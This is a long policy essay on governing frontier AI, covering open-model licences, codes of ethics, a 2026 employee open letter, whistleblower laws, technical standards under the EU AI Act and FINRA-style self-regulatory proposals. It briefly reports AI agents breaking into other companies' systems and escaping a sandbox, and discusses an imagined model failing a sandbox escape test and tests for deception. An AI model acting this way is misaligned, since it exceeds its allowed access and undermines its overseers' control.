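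Open-model developers can also restrict use through a licence. In 2022 BigScience, a large research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under a licence that lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions. A user who breaks the terms loses the right to use the model, and the licensor can sue. But the licence restrains users, not the developer, and the licensor must discover a breach before it can enforce the terms. Practitioners also disagree about whether such licences are proper. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not accept licences that exclude particular fields of use.

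Hosting platforms can act faster because they don't need a court. In 2022 the AI researcher Yannic Kilcher trained a model on posts from a notoriously abusive message board and put it on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face disabled downloads, but people had already downloaded more than a thousand copies. A platform can remove a model or close an uploader's account, but the uploader can move to another site. This is also one company enforcing its terms on its users, which is professional self-government only to the extent that practitioners have a say in those terms.

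OpenAI made the best-known attempt to create a release norm among practitioners in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for spam and fake news. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Meanwhile, a student named Connor Leahy had tried to replicate the full model and announced that he would publish his version, but other researchers persuaded him not to. Two researchers at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version in August, and no practitioner body had any way to penalize them.

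### Do codes change decisions?

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a code has any effect without a penalty. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told a control group of 34 students and 56 professionals that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the other 29 students and 49 professionals that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas in random order, each with two possible actions and an "unsure" option.

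Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the 11 dilemmas. In one dilemma, based on Volkswagen's diesel scandal, the developer could write software that would cheat an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to write the software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

Only 39 of the 105 professionals had known that the ACM had a code. Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal may have mattered more, since all 19 students who recognised the story declined to write the cheating software. However, students who follow such news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

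The experiment measured what people said they would do, and a larger sample might have revealed a small effect.

A later, larger randomised trial, described in *Codes of ethics in IT* (2025), also found no measurable effect. In it, 225 IT students and professionals answered similar questions, some of them after a multimedia presentation of the same ACM code. Both experiments only tested the effect of showing people a code, so they are weak evidence about a code whose violation could end someone's career. But they make it hard to believe that publishing better principles will change much.

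### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026), a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. They wrote that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They warned that society might need more time, but that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

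The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day. It has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter were anonymous. The total had passed 1,300 by 4 August, when Congressman Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, backed the letter and called for mandatory rules.

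The signatories were still a small share of the companies' staff. Andrew Trask compared the signatures with employee numbers on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind, according to thezvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The employee totals include people in sales and administration, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher.

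Anthropic said that it supported the petition. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Google was vaguer, telling Metz and Ghaffary (*More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*) that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely. In these replies, no company committed to giving its engineers any new power.

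The letter was more a petition to the state than an exercise of professional authority. The signers neither promised to refuse any work nor set a standard that a colleague could break. Signing required a job at a frontier company, so a recruiter or an account executive could sign but an independent researcher could not. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed, wanted democratic processes to decide the pace of progress. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who also signed, came closer to self-government when he said he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

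Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the wording was far too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it at once. The comparison is a little unfair to the signers, because an engineer who closes a bridge does not expect a competitor to open a more dangerous one next door. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone, and the same is true of any one company's staff.

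Earlier in the year, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had signed "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The letter urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. It was closer to professional self-government because it concerned how the signers' own work would be used, though it still left the decision with management.

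### Employers and the law

Practitioners depend on the companies they would have to restrain. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, a 2026 guide for teachers and students, describes an employee who objects to a task until her employer threatens to fire her. According to the guide, someone with a mortgage and a family may give in, while a mathematician who can easily find another job may leave. Jacob Coxon signed Pacing the Frontier before he left Anthropic. Resigning kept his conscience clear but left the company with one fewer worried employee.

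Many engineers also have little say over what their company builds or how customers use it. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) cites research in which software engineers worried mostly about how customers would use a technology, but had little power to influence that use. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) points out that management usually decides whether a company should build a product at all.

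California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act now protects some employees who report dangers. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, but need not show that the company broke a law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to whoever used it. The Act's protection against retaliation does not cover contractors, staff in other jobs or disclosures to the press.

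The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, and it protects contractors as well as employees. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers nationally.

These laws mostly protect people who report, but an engineer who wants to govern her own practice also needs to be able to refuse. California's general labour law protects an employee who refuses to take part in something illegal. If a release is lawful but reckless, she may report it to the attorney general and still have to choose between helping with it and losing her job.

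### A licence for safety officers

A licence could give a developer's refusal some weight, but most software engineers, unlike doctors and lawyers, have no licence to lose. The ACM opposed licensing them in 1999 because it thought licensing was premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. The American body that ran a licensing exam for software engineers dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

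Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests a narrower licence as part of his plan for a self-regulatory organisation. Each developer would designate safety officers, who would together form a cross-company committee with direct access to the organisation's board. The organisation could require the people who sign off mandatory safety evaluations to hold its licence. Thomas thinks this would make them personally accountable and give them a credential they could take to another employer.

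A code describes good conduct in general terms, while a licensed officer would sign for a particular result. That specificity may help. IESE Business School describes an experiment on honesty oaths in which the most effective oath named the behaviour in question. But the participants were reporting income in a study and were under no pressure to ship a product.

Thomas does not say what would happen if an officer refused to sign. If the rules let a company deploy a model without her signature, her refusal is only advice that management can overrule. If they require it, the release stops, and the company has to fix the model, appeal or find another officer who will sign. To close the obvious loophole of finding another officer, the organisation could require the first to file her reasons with the committee and anyone who signs later to answer them. It would also have to review any dismissal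 that followed a refusal, since otherwise a company could appoint more agreeable officers. An officer who signed carelessly could lose her licence, which would bar her from this kind of work at every company and give her a reason to resist her employer that she lacks today.

Licence holders also have a reason to keep others out. The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that occupational licensing usually ends up serving the occupation's members, who gain when fewer people may compete with them. This could easily happen in AI. An exam built around the methods of the largest companies would favour their staff over open-source contributors and self-taught researchers, and it could be defended on safety grounds. Thomas's licence avoids the worst of this because it covers only those who sign evaluations, so anyone could still train a model or publish a criticism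 of one. It would be wise to keep it that narrow and to let people from outside the companies help set the exam.

### Who decides about the failed model

In the imagined case of the model that failed its sandbox test, practitioners think the people who can rerun the test, including safety researchers at other companies and outside the industry, should decide whether it is sound. If they find a serious fault, the association should correct the test and run it again. If they don't, neither the developer's managers nor the government department that wants the model should be allowed to order an engineer to help release the model. The department's own engineers would have the same duty, because the duty comes with the work, whoever the employer is.

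At present the developer could overrule its safety staff, who might then report a catastrophic danger or resign. If the rules required a licensed safety officer at the company to sign off on the release, her refusal would delay it while others examined the test.

But rerunning the test cannot settle the whole dispute. Engineers are better placed than a minister to estimate the chance that the model will escape, but they have no special claim to decide how much of that risk the public should accept in return for safer computer networks. Most of the people who would bear the risk are outside the profession. Engineers can insist that the department hear their estimate before it decides, and any who still think the release reckless can refuse to take part in it.

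## Position three: standards bodies should write the technical rules

Researchers who agree that a sandbox test is faulty still have to write a better one and to get competing companies to use it. Standards bodies specialise in this work, publishing specifications for making, testing or managing things, ideally in enough detail for a stranger to repeat a test and get the same result. The main international bodies for AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which share a committee on the subject. Their European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC.

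Under this position, a legislature decides what AI systems must achieve, and standards bodies work out how developers can achieve it and prove they have. Steam boilers are an encouraging precedent. After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, American states began passing differing boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a common code in 1915, and most states eventually wrote it into law. Explosions became rare, though better steel and inspections by insurers also helped.

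### Why a committee might do better than a ministry

A standards committee can include people who have run the tests in question, while a ministry would usually have to hire them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, similarly argued in February 2026 that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical specialists and knowledge of the industry. It was replying to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions.

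A committee can also bring opposed interests together. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Nobody has a veto, but the committee has to try to resolve serious objections. A smaller developer such as Cohere, whose chief executive complained of a safety "cartel", could therefore object to a test that only the largest companies can afford to run. However, people who need one another's agreement often settle on vague wording, which makes a safety test nearly useless.

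Standards cross borders more easily than laws do, which helps developers that sell one model everywhere and would much rather pass one test than a separate one in each country. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, and those members must adopt each European standard as a national one and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The first standard written for the AI Act appeared in July 2026, and BSI, the British standards body, announced its own edition in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), although the Act is not British law. World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

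### Who sits, who pays and who votes

Only national standards bodies, one per country, vote on ISO and IEC standards. They also nominate experts to the working groups that write the drafts. The national bodies on a committee must approve a proposal for a new standard. They then comment on an early draft and vote on a later one in a twelve-week ballot. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A shorter final vote may follow. Companies have no vote, but they have plenty of influence because their employees do much of the drafting and a multinational can have staff in several national delegations.

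In Europe, JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, works in much the same way. One of its Norwegian members says in Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort* that he also leads the national group that collects Norwegian views on risk management, quality management and bias. When a draft is ready, the national bodies hold a public enquiry in which anyone may comment. They then normally take a formal vote, in which larger countries' votes count for more. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, but they neither vote nor write the drafts.

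Employers usually pay for their experts' time and travel, which favours richer organisations. The EU tries to correct this by funding four groups that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and trade unions. According to the Commission, the consumer group ANEC gets about €1.37 million a year on average and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, but these sums have to cover standards of every kind, not just AI. The groups have some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the drafts on risk and quality management, and the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. The environmental group mostly just follows the AI work.

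### How a private text gains public force

The AI Act relies on standards mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control the safety of a machine. The Act requires their developers to manage risks and arrange human oversight, for instance, but leaves much of the detail to "harmonised standards", European standards written at the Commission's request. The one that has progressed furthest is EN 18286, which covers quality management systems, the documented procedures a company uses to control its design and testing.

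The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act passed, and revised the request in June 2025. JTC 21 drafted EN 18286, and the public enquiry began in late 2025. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a sales listing for the document, shows that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It had no special legal effect at that point, and companies could use or ignore it.

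The Commission then has to assess whether a standard meets the Act's requirements. Its checklist includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, as it did for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026.

Under Article 40 of the Act, that citation means authorities must presume that a developer who follows the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers. They can rebut the presumption, but they have to show why. A developer may ignore the standard and prove compliance in another way, though this is riskier and probably more expensive. Following the standard makes a greater difference for certain biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, because a developer may assess its own system if it has applied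 harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it must usually go to an outside assessor.

If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or produce something inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. Developers who follow these get the same presumption of conformity, and those who don't must justify an alternative that is at least as good. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plan to write any, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to a standard after it has been cited, and the Commission may then withdraw the citation.

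Standards bodies have real independence over the text of their standards, but the state controls the legal effect. CEN has existed since 1961 and needs nobody's permission to publish a standard. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the drafting follows EU law and the result meets the legal requirements. However, the state grants the presumption of conformity and can withdraw it.

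### Late standards, later law

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's first deadline, April 2025, and a second in August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their structure and scope, how they fitted together, and how detailed the technical requirements were.

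That October the two bodies announced emergency measures in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and if the public enquiry on a draft went well, the bodies would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next edition. They aimed to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. In October 2026, the Commission had still cited only one of them, EN 18286. The draft on risk management had gone out for enquiry only in May, according to the cover page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 publications by JTC 21 and 35 more in development, but many of these are background reports or standards that give no presumption of conformity under the Act.

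In November 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI until standards and guidelines were ready. She told reporters that this was not a retreat from the rules, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The EU adopted the change in July 2026. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attribute the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Rules for uses such as hiring and policing moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery and toys moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. These are delays of sixteen and twelve months, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

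When unfinished standards postpone legal duties, companies that dislike those duties have little reason to hurry, though nothing suggests that anyone in JTC 21 delayed on purpose. The Commission could have reduced the incentive to delay by preparing common specifications early. In October 2026 it proposed clearer deadlines and clearer rules for using common specifications, which, with other changes, would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Parliament and the member states have yet to agree. Even four years is a long time in AI. Nobody in 2022 could have written a test for the abilities of the agents that escaped from OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026.

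### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, in a separate chapter, so the high-risk standards were not aimed at frontier models as such. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Developers have a code of practice instead.

The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting in 2024 and 2025. Thirteen independent experts, many of them academics, led the work, and about a thousand people from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments could comment on successive drafts. Developers also had their own workshops. The final text came out in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta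 refused to sign.

A company that signs can demonstrate compliance by keeping to the code, and the Commission focuses its supervision on whether it does so. The Commission may also take the company's commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties, but must explain how it meets them and can expect more questions. Signing does not give a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards or common specifications can provide.

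In some respects the code is stricter than the statute. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, observe that relatively little of the Act addresses malicious misuse, while signatories of the code take on extensive duties to prevent it. But each signatory also sets its own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable, subject to the code's requirements, and somebody has to interpret those requirements. One commitment requires companies to decide who inside the firm oversees, owns and monitors risk, and who checks the others. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting this commitment, using the methods lawyers apply to statutes.

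The code took less than a year to write, so technical rules don't have to be late. It was faster partly because the experts in charge did not need national bodies to vote on it. But the people who drafted it answered to a public office, so it is weaker evidence for letting standards bodies write the rules.

### Political choices in technical language

Critics object that standards committees settle political questions as though they were technical. Engineers can measure how often a hiring system wrongly rejects women and how often it wrongly rejects men, but deciding how large a gap is tolerable means deciding who should bear the harm from its errors. A rule that a human must be able to override a system "where appropriate" raises the same difficulty, since somebody has to decide when that is.

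Even a definition can contain such a choice. In 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the Commission considered whether following it would satisfy the Act's rules on quality management. The Commission decided it would not, partly because the standard and the Act rest on fundamentally different ideas of "risk". ISO's management standards treat risk as uncertainty in meeting an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage the first kind of risk well while imposing the second kind on everybody else. The public check worked in this case because the Commission read the standard closely and found it insufficient.

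Who makes these choices matters more if one side has most of the seats. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry involvement in standard-setting could weaken the constraints on AI agents. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 members of JTC 21 and classed 55% as representing companies or consultancies, 16% as academics and 9% as civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission replied that in a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The two figures may be closer than they seem, since a consultant could count as corporate in one survey and independent in the other. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a personal login, and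 the members' list there does not give their employers. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal who else took part when they use information from a meeting, unless it is in the official minutes or they have consent.

A headcount may not be the right measure of influence, because an expert who can spend half of every week on a draft will shape it more than three volunteers who only come to the meetings. Frontier developers can afford to pay for that time.

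### What the EU court decided

Critics also complain that people have to pay to read rules that affect their legal rights. The EU's Court of Justice has considered the legal status of standards in two cases, neither about AI.

*James Elliott* (2016) began with a youth centre in Dublin. James Elliott Construction built it on crushed rock from a supplier called Irish Asphalt, but pyrite in the rock made it swell, and the floors and walls cracked. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such rock, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret a text that a private body had written. The EU court held that it could. It reasoned that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, because the Commission requests and supervises the work and because following the standard brings legal advantages. The judges added that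 an Irish court did not have to follow the standard when deciding whether the supplier had broken its contract.

If a standard is law, people should presumably be able to read it. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) the court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards. It did not abolish copyright in standards, and shops still sell them.

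The ruling did not extend to the drafting process. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, pointed out in April 2026 that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The Commission maintains that drafts and minutes are not EU law and that releasing them would damage the standards bodies' commercial interests, so in its view the public has a right to read the text only once it is too late to change it.

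CEN and CENELEC reply that anyone can comment on their drafts during a public enquiry, and that they have publicised the AI work more than usual, with a website and a newsletter for about 500 subscribers. The consumer group ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The Commission adds that if it applied its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, no AI developer could take part, and the committee would lose much of the knowledge it needs.

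That is a good reason to let developers help write the standards, but not to conceal which participants work for them. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission's reform proposal would add transparency duties and provide free access to finished standards. Publishing affiliations and minutes would cost little and answer much of the complaint about secrecy, but the standards would still involve value judgments that are not technical.

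### Who decides about the failed model

Supporters of this position would ask who wrote the sandbox test that the model failed. A smaller rival has reason to be suspicious of a test that a few large developers wrote among themselves. The developer could less plausibly call the test a competitor's trick if it had gone through ISO and IEC, with comments from outsiders and votes by national bodies. The developer, or the government department that wants the model, could still present evidence that the test is badly designed and ask for a revision, but the published test would stand until the committee agreed to change it.

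But the standards body could not stop the release. ISO and CEN do not inspect models or fine anyone, and an independent certifier can only refuse a certificate. Any penalty has to come from a customer who insists on the certificate, the association that expels the member, or the state. Some American proposals would give a standards body enforcement powers, which would make it more like a self-regulatory organisation. If the Commission had cited the test under the AI Act, the developer would lose the presumption of conformity, but it could still try to show in another way that it had met its legal duties, and the AI Office would judge whether it had.

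The slow pace of standards would be a serious problem. EN 18286 took nearly three and a half years to get from the Commission's request to its citation, and a developer with a finished model will not wait that long for a committee to correct a bad test. This position would only work with an urgent procedure for withdrawing or amending a faulty test within weeks, which means letting a small group act before everyone has agreed.

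It would also make sense to divide the job between a standards body and a public authority. The standards body can specify how to build the sandbox, how many attempts the model gets and what evidence an evaluator must keep. The public authority should set the pass mark, since that is a choice about acceptable risk. The two roles will always overlap somewhat, because whoever defines an escape attempt also decides part of what the test will catch.

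## Position four: an industry body supervised by government

People who hold the fourth position would have a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) both write and enforce safety rules, whereas a standards committee can write a sandbox test but can't make anyone take it. The industry would pay for the SRO, and a government agency could overrule it. The United States already regulates stockbrokers, futures traders, the electricity grid and horse racing this way. In 2026 a law student, the head of Google DeepMind and the Treasury secretary all wanted to do the same for AI.

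### How FINRA works

The brokers' regulator, FINRA, is the model for nearly all of these plans. Every brokerage firm must belong to it to trade securities, and individual brokers must register with it too. They cannot choose a different regulator, whereas a company that wants to list its shares can choose among stock exchanges with different rules. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, according to Thomas (2026) in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is nearly as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

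FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 from the industry. A minor rule change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A thorough rewrite needs public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to or delete FINRA's rules on its own initiative, though it rarely does.

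Suppose a broker keeps buying and selling a pensioner's shares just to earn commission. FINRA can demand the records, fine him, make him repay the pensioner, or bar him from the business for good. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. He can resign, but then he can no longer work as a broker.

FINRA seldom vets particular investments before firms sell them, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*. It mostly polices how brokers behave. An AI body would have to judge the product before release, so the AI plans resemble FINRA more in structure than in daily work.

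The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is closer in purpose, because it exists to prevent rare disasters. Its standards were voluntary until a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In 2005 Congress provided for mandatory standards, which bind the companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid whether or not they have joined NERC. Its trustees are independent of the industry, although utilities vote on draft standards. NERC has more control over its own rules than FINRA does. Its supervisor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, can order it to propose a standard on a subject and can send back a draft, but cannot write the standard itself.

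### The restrictions on Fable 5

In May 2026 President Trump was planning an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. His adviser David Sacks persuaded him to scrap it in a last-minute call, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Trump later signed a slimmed-down version with a voluntary review system, so officials who thought a new model was dangerous had no regular procedure for holding it back.

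In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI then significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies considered these measures excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The government had improvised both restrictions, and it lifted them within weeks after informal negotiations.

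*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this sort of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. Developers could not predict what would get a model withdrawn, and the public could not tell why it had come back. An SRO with a published test and a right of appeal would be an improvement, even if the government was right to worry about Fable 5.

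### The proposals of 2026

Thomas made his first proposal in April, while he was still a student at Harvard Law School. Anthropic had just dropped its promise not to release models without adequate safeguards, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Thomas thought competition would keep companies cutting corners until a single rule bound them all. He proposed that Congress create a supervising agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO. The Forum was an existing industry group that included all the major frontier developers except xAI. The SRO would deal only with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and AI systems acting on their own, and would leave copyright and job losses to others.

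Google adopted the idea in June and called the body a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Its version, set out in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), would begin with lighter requirements than Thomas's. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and auditors would check once a year whether it had followed that framework, so a company could pass the early audits by following a weak one. Companies could correct problems before the auditors finished their report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Audits against common technical standards would come later, once those standards existed. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as voluntary when he introduced the paper.

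Google also proposed benchmarks for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but did not list attempts to escape human control. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objected that Google was helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The choice of subjects matters because a FARO that tested only for the listed dangers might approve the model in the imagined case without putting it in a sandbox.

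Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed broader tests in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, including tests for deception and for attempts to bypass safety guardrails. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The new body would at first write its tests with the developers' help, but would later keep some tests of its own secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

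People who rarely agree welcomed the essay. According to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI called the plan thoughtful, Elon Musk called it a good starting point, and even Sacks preferred it to direct regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory. He was right to ask for one, because Hassabis would make the tests compulsory after they had been "shown to be effective" without saying who would judge that. A company that disliked the results could always find another flaw in the method.

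Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the government, for a regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan was meant to satisfy both banks afraid of AI-assisted cyberattacks and developers tired of unpredictable restrictions. But Claims Journal, which carried the report, noted that it was unclear which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

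### What became of them by December

Officials presented the FINRA-style plan to Trump and to several AI companies in mid-August. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg raised concerns about it in a call with Trump. In an essay that month, he argued that delaying a model's release by even a month would add "significant risk to American leadership" over China. By early September the White House was also considering a voluntary ratings scheme like the one Hollywood uses for films, according to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*. Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk then spoke to Trump about a plan for an industry-funded regulator and stalled it, Hindustan Times reports. Musk had praised Hassabis's version in July. A draft executive order calling for an AI SRO had also circulated inside the administration but got no further, according to The Information's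 *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

Trump instead got the White House Accord, the voluntary pledge that six companies signed in September. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company would therefore choose its own auditor and review the results through its own board.

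An SRO was still possible. On 4 October, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force", whose members include Bessent, to recommend ways of overseeing AI (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has 120 days (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026), or until the beginning of February 2027. Hassabis had told Axios that he wanted his standards body operating before the end of 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a private standards body without the federal supervision that Google and Hassabis had both asked for. Congress had not enacted Thomas's plan or any other compulsory testing scheme.

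### Thomas's design

Thomas returned to the subject on 30 July and worked out how an AI SRO would run, including details that the other plans leave open. Whether such a body protects the public depends largely on those details.

Any developer with a model trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations would have to join. Thomas wants a capability test to replace this threshold eventually, and the supervisor would decide when and how. Hassabis would leave this decision to the standards body, and Google would let either the body or a federal standards institute make it. Thomas's choice is safer, because existing members would otherwise decide which of their competitors had to bear the costs and who got a vote.

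In April Thomas wanted every member company to have a board seat. By July he preferred that the companies elect a smaller number of industry governors, so that no firm could easily push through a rule that suited only itself. Independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. A new independent governor would need the support of separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Companies would find it difficult to fill the board with allies, but they could block anyone they considered too strict. Political pressure would probably focus on the same appointments. According to Mint, Zuckerberg urged that appointees under the FINRA-style plan share Trump's preference for light regulation, and did not ask Trump to abandon the plan.

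Technical staff, some on loan from member companies, would draft the rules, and the board and the supervisor would have to approve them. Thomas recognizes that an SRO might write only the minimum the statute required, so he would let the supervisor demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. This would combine the powers of NERC's supervisor with those of the SEC. The supervisor could change a rule only within the SRO's subject matter and would have to give reasons, and a court could review any dispute over the change.

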